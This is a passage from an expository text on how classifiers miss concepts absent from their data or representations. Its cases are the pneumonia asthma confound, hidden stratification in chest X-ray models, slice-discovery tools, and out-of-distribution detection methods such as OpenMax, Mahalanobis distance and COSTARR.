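Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For a linear model, a short calculation gives its size. Let R be a patient's risk of death in percentage points. Let A be 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the patient receives intensive care and 0 otherwise. Suppose the truth is

R = a + bA + cC,

where b is the effect of asthma and c the effect of intensive care. The dataset doesn't include C, but C is related to A. If a share m of patients without asthma receive intensive care, and a share m + d of those with asthma do, then

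C = m + dA + r,

where r is the remaining variation, which averages zero in both groups. Substituting this into the first equation gives

R = (a + cm) + (b + cd)A + cr.

A model given only A will therefore estimate the effect of asthma as b + cd, which is the true effect plus the product of the missing variable's effect and its association with asthma.

In an example with invented numbers, asthma adds 3 points of risk, intensive care removes 8, and asthma patients receive intensive care 75 percentage points more often. The fitted effect of asthma is 3 + (−8 × 0.75) = −3, so asthma appears to lower risk by 3 points.

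Suppose the risk is 12% for a patient with neither asthma nor intensive care, asthma raises it by 3 percentage points, and intensive care lowers it by 8. If 10% of patients without asthma and 85% of those with asthma receive intensive care, the average risk is 12 − 0.8 = 11.2% for patients without asthma and 15 − 6.8 = 8.2% for those with it. If a hospital relies on the 8.2% figure and sends an asthma patient home, her risk is 15% because she doesn't receive intensive care.

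More records would only bring the estimate closer to −3. With these effects, asthma appears protective only when the gap in care exceeds 37.5 percentage points. If the gap were 30 points, asthma would seem to add 0.6 points instead of 3. That would be a serious underestimate, but its direction would be right, so a doctor reading the model might not object.

The formula is exact only for linear models. If the model has other inputs, d is the association that remains after accounting for them. Logistic regression and neural networks do not follow this formula, but they can also attribute the effect of intensive care to asthma.

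One remedy is to record the care and add it to the model, but separating the effect of care from the effect of asthma requires data on enough comparable asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. Caruana notes in the 2017 slides that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical, since researchers would have to withhold treatment from people who need it.

### What a readable model exposed

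The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew how they might fix the asthma problem, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that a network might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

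Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that was meant to be both accurate and readable. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. It describes each with 46 features, including age, medical history, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. The model is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M. It calculates

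log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of features,

where x₁ is the first feature and f₁ is a curve that the software learns from the data. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. Anyone can plot f₁ and see how much each value of the feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs.

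The researchers trained several kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA²M | 0.858 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. On this dataset, the neural networks of the 1990s had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, so the readable model was roughly as accurate as those networks.

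The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. An expert can delete this graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease to the list. The researchers had worried about what else the old neural network had learned. According to the summary, it had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

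Readable models still depend on a reader noticing that something is odd. The graph for heart rate, for example, showed no difference between rates from 40 to 120. The researchers checked and found that the dataset contained no rates in that range. Apparently, whoever compiled it had entered zero for both normal and unmeasured rates, and 91% of patients had a zero.

Editing the asthma graph doesn't supply the missing concept either. If an expert deletes the graph, the model treats asthma as neutral, although untreated asthma patients are at higher risk. Related features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, may still reflect some of the benefit of intensive care. For the graph to show the higher risk, the expert has to draw it in by hand, because the data cannot provide it.

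### A collapsed lung with and without a drain

In the second case, the missing distinction was visible in the input. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The collection's pneumothorax label, one of 14 condition labels, covers patients with and without a drain.

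A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive calls that were correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

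About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a pneumothorax is usually benign once treated but life-threatening if untreated. A hospital that relied on the network to find new cases would be using it on the patients for whom it worked worst, and those it missed could go without a drain they needed.

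An invented example shows how an average can hide this failure. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. If 80% of cases have a drain, it detects 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86% overall, even though it misses half of the patients without a drain, who most need to be detected.

The training labels did not distinguish patients already treated with a chest drain from untreated patients. A drain was strong evidence for the label, so using it improved the network's score in training. The drain became a misleading cue to the lung's condition because the labels lacked this distinction. Medical researchers call unlabelled groups like these "hidden stratification".

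### Three ways to look for hidden groups

Experts can define the important groups in advance and label the test set accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. This method shows clearly how a model performs on the listed groups, but it cannot reveal a group that no expert thought to include. It is also laborious, and companies seldom publish even basic subgroup results. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 19% of the devices came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

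Experts can also start from the errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. They don't need a complete list of groups, but they have to notice what the errors have in common, which is hard when a group is rare or its signs are subtle.

The remaining option is to have software group the images and check whether the classifier does worse on some groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, applying k-means, a standard algorithm that clusters similar lists of numbers, to the network's representations of pneumothorax images. Only 17% of images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The network's representation therefore contained information about drains, even though the images had no labels for them. The same method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The classifier was much better at recognising abnormal images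 with metal hardware (AUC 0.98) than abnormal images overall (0.91), but hardware appeared in similar shares of the two clusters, 29% and 26%.

### How one discovery method works

A more elaborate method, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, has three steps.

1. *Embed.* A separate encoder turns each image into a representation, called an embedding. This encoder has learned from images paired with text, so it can also embed phrases, and a phrase gets numbers similar to those of the images it describes.
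2. *Slice.* The software looks for groups of images that have similar embeddings and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error. For each image and each possible group j, it calculates P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ. Here z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the classifier's prediction. The software adjusts the groups to make the images, labels and predictions as probable as possible overall. A larger γ makes errors matter more and appearance less.
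3. *Describe.* The software averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

Suppose the classifier has called some X-rays healthy when they show a collapsed lung without a drain. These X-rays have the same true label and the same prediction, and their embeddings may be similar, so the second step can group them together. The third step might then describe the group with a phrase about missing drains.

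Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often this works in 1,235 tests using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, they knew of at least one group on which a classifier did badly. *Domino* found 36% of these groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, *Domino*'s first-choice phrase for a group was the correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on why the classifier failed.

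The tests also showed that, for classifiers trained on photographs, the software got much better results by searching embeddings from an outside model than by searching the classifier's own representation. The difference was far smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, presumably because it had to represent the cue to use it. This would explain why simple clustering worked for chest drains. But searching a classifier's representation is unlikely to reveal a concept that is entirely missing from it.

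### How often the search finds the right group

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, ran a stricter test. They deliberately mislabelled certain kinds of training image so that they knew where each classifier would fail. A search method got credit for a blind spot only if it returned groups of images that came mostly from that blind spot and together covered most of it. On simple drawings of shapes, *Domino* found 64% of the blind spots, and the team's own method, PlaneSpot, found 88%. On real photographs, the rates fell to 38% and 48%, even though the team had relaxed the criteria.

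The methods did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged the blind spots into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots, such as "elephants with people", than with broader ones, such as "zebras". This is a problem for medicine, where the groups that matter may be both rare and specific. However, Plumb and colleagues created their blind spots by mislabelling images, and they acknowledge that naturally occurring blind spots may behave differently.

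Even when the software finds a useful group, people have to work out what it represents. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The researchers then tested each description on other photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object. Of the testable descriptions, 73% were correct with groups from *Domino*, 49% with groups from PlaneSpot and 35% with randomly chosen errors. Only *Domino* was significantly better than random errors.

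Descriptions that seemed to fit were no more reliable. When a description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions of software-made groups. This is because the software selects errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If the software returns only the 10% that the classifier missed, a user will see a consistent set of failures and may conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures. The three students who saw the same group also gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time.

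These results justify using discovery software to suggest problems if someone checks each suggestion on new images, but they don't justify treating a search that finds no problems as evidence that a model is safe. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give users a false sense of security.

### Chest X-rays in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods also use written reports. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared the X-rays that a pneumothorax classifier got right with those it got wrong, and retrieved the sentences from radiology reports that best matched the difference. Many of these sentences mentioned chest tubes. OpenAI's GPT-4o used them to propose features the classifier might be relying on, and the software tested each proposal on the images. The classifier was right on about 98% of the pneumothorax images that the software classed as showing a tube and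 31% of the rest.

Ghosh and colleagues then retrained only the classifier's last layer, using data that balanced images with and without each suspected feature. Accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes rose from 60.3% to 76.2%. (The starting figure is much higher than 31%, so the size of the gap evidently depends on how the patients are selected.) Since the earlier layers stayed the same, the representation must already have contained useful information about the lung that the last layer had underused. However, the method depends on text, so the language model is unlikely to propose a feature that radiologists never mention in their reports.

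The position from which staff take an X-ray also matters. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a search for groups of model errors on *CheXpert*, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The sampled images from the high-error group were all frontal views for ill patients and all side views from the left for healthy patients.

Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, using an expanded version of the same collection with 223,228 images and unusually detailed patient records. They then divided the test images into 15 groups with a simplified version of *Domino*. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, and from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and type of image. The share of enlarged hearts it detected ranged from 10% to 98% across the *Domino* groups, and from 39%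 to 60% across the recorded groups.

Part of that second difference comes from the method, which groups images partly by the classifier's predictions. If a group consists mostly of images the classifier called positive, the classifier will have detected nearly every enlarged heart in it and wrongly flagged nearly every normal one. This happened in the group with the lowest accuracy, where the classifier detected 98% of enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of normal ones. The group is still a useful warning about overconfidence, because the classifier's scores there were too high and none of the recorded factors explained why.

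Other groups were easier to interpret. One consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the classifier detected only about 10% of their enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors review such patients' images themselves. Another group included many people with pacemakers. The researchers used membership of this group as a label and retrained the classifier to do better on its worst group. The classifier's accuracy on pacemaker patients, averaged over those with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so an improvement this small could be due to chance.

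The records could not explain every group. Two groups with similar descriptions, both containing many images with medical devices, differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts detected. When the researchers added bright lines and hospital tags to images, the search separated all four combinations of the two marks, but the marks were deliberately strong cues.

The search results also depend on the outside model that embeds the images. When Bissoto and colleagues used a general-purpose model, none of the 15 groups was linked to lung disease. When they used a model trained on biomedical images and text, four groups were linked to lung disease, but a link to body mass index disappeared. A search tool can therefore lack concepts too. The researchers propose combining several outside models.

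In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) use software to group X-rays by their proportions of coarse patterns and fine detail, rather than by learned representations. They argue that neural networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task, so a search of their representations may miss differences in image quality that cause failures. For three lung conditions, classifiers' AUCs varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much.

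AUC was often much lower on images with unusual profiles, though it was higher for two conditions in a Spanish collection. Differences in the images' appearance or the patients' demographics did not readily explain these results. Hospitals could use such a profile to decide which X-rays a radiologist should check, but it doesn't show which distinction to add to the labels.

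## Image classifiers shown a kind of object they never learned

The chest X-ray network failed on a subgroup of a labeled condition. An image classifier can also be shown an object that belongs to none of its classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified the three with 95% accuracy. They then gave it photographs of dogs.

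When Li and colleagues plotted the network's representations in two dimensions, the points for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Training had never required a feature that separates the two animals, because any feature that distinguishes a furry animal from an airplane or a truck is enough for these three classes. The researchers also ran a standard test for unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far a representation lies from those of the training images. It scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

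A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, and a distance test can fail even when the right features are present, so neither result proves that the features were missing. Li and colleagues used a probe to check more directly whether larger networks lacked the features.

*A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes a project in which biologists count stream insects from photographs to assess the health of streams. The project's classifier covers 54 kinds of small animal and is about 90% accurate. If someone catches a 55th kind, an ordinary classifier will count it as one of the 54.

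### Why the network has to pick a known class

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. It multiplies each feature by a weight for that class, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …],

where z_k is the logit for class k and the sum runs over all the classes the network knows.

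Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 6 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1, so the network gives cat a probability of 403.4 / 407.1, or 99.1%, truck 0.7% and airplane 0.2%. If a photograph of a dog produces the same features, it gets the same logits, and the network classifies it as a cat with 99.1% confidence.

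Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all three, so the three probabilities add up to 1 and leave nothing for "none of these".

Softmax is also unaffected by how strong the evidence is overall. Subtracting 5 from every logit gives 1, −4 and −5. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, so the cat still gets 99.1%. A picture that matches all three classes poorly can therefore receive the same confidence as one that matches a class well.

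*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes errors by a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball, and a fish from outside its classes as a hammerhead shark. Developers can add an "other" class for irrelevant objects they expect, but they cannot collect examples of every object they don't expect. Bendale and Boult wanted a network that classifies known objects and rejects the rest, a task called open-set recognition.

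The OpenMax method uses the whole pattern of logits. An image of a hammerhead normally raises the logits for other sharks and for whales too, but not the logit for baseballs. For each class, OpenMax averages the patterns of the correctly classified training images and records how far the most distant ones lie from the average. If a new image's pattern is unusually far from the average for its apparent class, OpenMax moves some of the probability to an "unknown" class.

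OpenMax rejected many odd images that a threshold on softmax confidence let through. But Bendale and Boult acknowledge that a new kind of shark may produce a pattern too similar to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject it. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) review later experiments and conclude that OpenMax does little better than a good ordinary classifier.

### Confidence far from the training data

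Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network can be highly confident about inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

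An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit grows or falls at a steady rate, and since the rates differ, the gap between the highest logit and the others keeps widening. For example, if the logits of two classes are 2t and t when the input is multiplied by t, the network's confidence in the first class is 73% at t = 1 and 99.995% at t = 10. Hein and colleagues show that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rates in the region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that the input has to be scaled up further to reach the same confidence.

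Some classifiers become less confident on inputs far from their training examples. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes to the scores, and its contribution shrinks as the input gets farther away. Far from all the examples, the scores approach zero and the classes get equal probabilities.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that many ordinary networks also become less confident as their inputs become less like the training data. Across eight datasets of images and text, the predictions drifted towards the best single prediction the network could make without using the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of airplanes, cats and trucks would drift towards a probability of one third for each.

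Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of their networks. Unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights less well, so the signal from the input shrank in the later layers. The biases, which are the same for every input, then determined most of the output. The biases alone gave something close to the average answer.

This drift can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while always abstaining gives 0. Abstaining is therefore the best fixed answer, and a network that drifts towards its best fixed answer will tend to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

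The two results apply in different conditions. The theorem of Hein and colleagues needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, although Hein and colleagues note that networks can be overconfident on those too. Kang and colleagues saw the drift in networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, when those inputs matched the learned weights poorly. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool a network, and they cannot yet say exactly when the drift will occur.

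Neither result helps much with the dogs. The network represents them among the cats, close to its training data, so there is little reason for the signal to shrink. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then gave it dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

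### How detectors look for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the label. A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags those that score above a threshold.

The simplest detector uses the highest class probability. If the network gives an image 40%, 35% and 25% for the three classes, the detector flags it, but if the top probability is 99.1%, it lets the image through. Some detectors use the highest logit instead, which preserves the difference between a top logit of 6 and a top logit of 1 that softmax discards. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that using the highest logit can help substantially when there are many classes. In most of the tests by Rabinowitz and colleagues, however, the highest probability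 did better.

Other detectors measure distance in the representation. For the Mahalanobis distance, which Li and colleagues used on the dogs, the software first averages the representations of the training images in each class. It also records how much the features usually vary around these averages, and how they vary together. For a new image with representation z, the novelty score is the smallest value, over all classes c, of

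(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average for class c and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. Dividing by Σ makes a difference count for more if the feature is normally steady. Suppose an image differs from the class average by 2 on each of two unrelated features, one with a variance of 4 and the other with a variance of 0.25. The first adds 4/4 = 1 to the score and the second adds 4/0.25 = 16.

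The third approach, outlier exposure, changes the training. Developers collect images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to give every class an equal probability on them. The quantity that training minimises is

error on known images + α × error on outliers,

where α sets how much the outliers matter. After training, the detector flags images with low confidence as before. Hein and colleagues used a version of this with random noise as the outliers. For each noise image, their software also searched nearby for the variation on which the network was most confident, and trained on that. Confidence fell on noise and also on unrelated collections of real pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

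Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the same measure as the AUC in the hospital studies, but it compares new and known images instead of patients who died and patients who survived. If two known images score 1 and 4 and two new ones score 2 and 5, the new image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC of 0.537 for the dogs means that a dog scored as more unusual than a known image in only 53.7% of pairs.

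### Unusual, uncertain or new

Li and colleagues argue that none of these detectors measures whether an input is new. A distance test measures whether the input's representation is unusual, and a probability test measures whether the network's output is split between known labels. New inputs often have both properties, which is why the detectors work as often as they do, but an input can be new and have neither.

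Networks can also be uncertain about images of classes they have learned. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label would be right. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other images of known classes, and probability-based detectors separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) lists four threats to a classifier. The input may be ambiguous, it may lie where training labels are unreliable or training data is sparse, or its class may be missing from training. A low top probability does not distinguish between these.

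A network can also be quite certain about a kind of image it never learned. ImageNet has no class for striped textures, yet ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on them as on known images, and detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images did no better than chance. Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three collections of new images, with the threshold set so that 95% of known images passed. The detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability let through 66.5% of the new images on average. The result was worse for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions, a source it had not trained on, passed as familiar.

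To find out why distance tests fail, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, which they call an oracle, to separate known from new images using their representations in four ImageNet classifiers. A real detector could not do this, because it would need labelled examples of the new objects it is meant to detect. If even the oracle misclassifies some new images as known, the representations overlap, and changing the distance formula is unlikely to help. The oracle did make such errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a more flexible probe might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

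However, the distance test did considerably worse than the oracle, so the networks also had useful features that the test didn't use. Li and colleagues used both known and new images to find the main directions in which the representations varied. They then ran the distance test on only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 most important directions, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for two of the four networks it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

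The failures therefore have two causes. Some distinctions are missing from the representation, and others are present but outweighed by irrelevant features. To fix the second cause, developers would have to know in advance what kind of new object to expect, because the directions that worked best for finding one kind of new image made the test worse at finding others.

Adding an extra class for everything else is the obvious fix, but it has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", presumably because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection for most image collections but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also made the network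 more than 10% less accurate on unusual pictures of classes it knew.

Averaging over many plausible versions of a network doesn't solve the problem either. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian detector that does this got worse with more training data. The extra data narrowed the range of plausible versions, so the averaged network became as overconfident as a single one.

Another method models the known images directly and flags any image that the model gives a low probability. Li and colleagues show the flaw in this method using single numbers instead of images. Suppose known values follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the known values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags the largest values and gets 0.92.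 It scores higher because the new values happen to be larger than most known ones, which can't be learned from any amount of data about the known values.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection of out-of-distribution inputs without assumptions about which of those inputs matter. Intuitively, every detector gives its lowest suspicion scores to some inputs, and the out-of-distribution inputs might be among them.

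Detection can still work in practice, because real novelties are not chosen to defeat the detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many detectors and found that none was best in every case. Which ones did well depended in a regular way on how the network arranged its representations and how different the new images were. They could predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network of a different design by measuring only how it arranged its representations. Using the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector. A shortlist can help when a detector fails to use features the network has learned, but not when the network never learned the needed feature.

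### Missing the familiar or finding the new

The familiarity hypothesis is an influential account of what detectors respond to. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) credits it to a 2022 paper by Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer. According to the hypothesis, detectors succeed mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features in an image, rather than to anything new in it. A network learns features that respond to patterns useful for its classes. An unknown object usually activates fewer of these features, so its logits are lower and the detector flags it.

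If this is right, a detector should make two kinds of mistake. It may flag a cat half hidden behind a sofa as new, because the cat shows fewer familiar features than usual. It may also miss a hedgehog sitting next to a cat, because the cat triggers all the usual features. The dogs are a further case, in which the new object itself triggers the familiar features.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this last case, in which new categories that closely resemble known ones tend to be confused with them at high confidence. The shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues measured also fit the hypothesis. In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), a network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble rejecting handwritten characters from other alphabets than rejecting noise. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because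 a detector that responded to new features would also find noise easier to reject.

Some observations fit this explanation less well. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that researchers have found weaker overall activity for unknown objects in some networks and stronger activity in others. An unknown object can evidently trigger features strongly, but in a different combination than a known class would.

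### Scoring what the network leaves out

Sivaprasad and Fritz accept that most detectors rely on familiarity and try to add what is missing. Their detector computes a distance score as before, then adds a second score for the part of the input that the network did not use. They rely on a special kind of network, called B-cos, whose whole calculation for a given image reduces to one set of weights. Training pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the image that affect the output. The novelty score is

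1 − cos(angle between the weights and the image),

where both are long lists of numbers. Imagine an image with only two parts, with values 3 and 4. If the weights are also 3 and 4, they point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the novelty score is 0. If the weights are 3 and 0, the network has ignored the second part. The cosine is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, and the novelty score is 0.4.

In one example, rockets are the normal class and the detector should flag everything else. Airplanes have representations close to those of rockets, so a distance score misses many airplanes, and the combined score catches more. On difficult benchmarks, the combination missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than the best earlier method. The overall gains were smaller. The AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.911 when the new classes closely resembled the known ones, and fell from 0.908 to 0.905 on a collection of cars.

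In principle, this method can detect something the encoder discarded, because it can compare the weights with the original pixels. But Sivaprasad and Fritz make that comparison only for flaws such as scratches on a product. To find new classes that closely resemble known ones, they compare the weights with features from a late layer of the network. If earlier layers have discarded what distinguishes a dog from a cat, that comparison cannot recover it.

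COSTARR, the method of Rabinowitz and colleagues, starts from the weights in the last layer. A feature that matters for one class is often irrelevant to another, so training gives it a weight near zero for that other class. Suppose the cat class has a weight of 6 for fur and 0.01 for some other feature. An image with a fur value of 1 and a value of 3 for the other feature gets a cat logit of 6 + 0.03 = 6.03. The second feature may be very unusual for a cat, but it barely changes the logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this attenuation and argue that it explains why ordinary detectors respond only when familiar features are missing.

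COSTARR therefore uses the features both before and after the weights are applied. It takes the class with the highest logit and joins the list of features to a second list, the same features multiplied by that class's weights. It measures the angle between this joined list and the average joined list for correctly classified training images of the class, and converts the angle to a similarity between 0 and 1. It then rescales the logit to the same range and multiplies it by the similarity. A low result suggests that the object is unknown or the label is wrong.

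For one ImageNet class, known images had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently put in that class had an average of 8.14. The logits hardly separate the two groups, whereas the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five ImageNet networks and four collections of unknown images. They measured accuracy on known and unknown images together, using a threshold chosen beforehand on other data. COSTARR scored highest in all 20 comparisons. On NINCO, a collection designed to exclude objects from the ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 0.693 with an older network and 0.788 with a recent one, compared with 0.675 and 0.744 for the highest-probability detector.

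These improvements are consistent, but COSTARR uses only features the network already computes. If a dog and a cat produce the same features, they also produce the same products, logits and COSTARR score.

### More features from broader training

The dog network would have had better features if it had first learned to recognise many other animals. Training a network on a large and varied collection of images before training it on the classes of interest generally makes new objects easier to detect. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were usually better at detecting new objects.

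Some of the improvement comes from earlier training on the supposedly new objects. Several of the best models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that was also the source of one set of test images. On that set, their detection scores rose sharply while their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. Pretraining supplied the missing concept, which is useful, but the test no longer measured how the models would handle objects absent from their training.

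Tests can also err in the opposite direction, by penalising a network for correctly recognising a known object in an image labelled as unknown. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that known objects appear in 59.5% of the images in Places, a widely used collection of scenes, and in 20% of those in a collection of textures.

Scale alone did not remove the problem. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error from new images whose representations the oracle could not separate from those of known ones. Li and colleagues found that as models grew, they were extremely slow to acquire the features needed to distinguish such similar images.

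### Rangoli patterns and microscope images

The network placed all the dogs among the cats, but a network can also spread a single unknown kind of object over many classes. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) gave two ImageNet classifiers 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns, and 100 microscope images. ImageNet has no class for either.

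Both classifiers scattered the pictures over many unrelated labels. In one classifier, the most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscope images. In the other, it covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for photographs of cats, dogs and cars. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Ponde and colleagues grouped individual breeds and types of car under broader labels. The samples were also small.

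The representations showed a similar pattern. For each kind of picture, Ponde and colleagues averaged the activity of each network's last features, then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far individual pictures departed from that average. Rangoli and microscope images varied much more than pictures of cats, dogs or cars. The networks had features that responded to the rangoli and microscope images, but no stable combination of those features corresponded to "rangoli".

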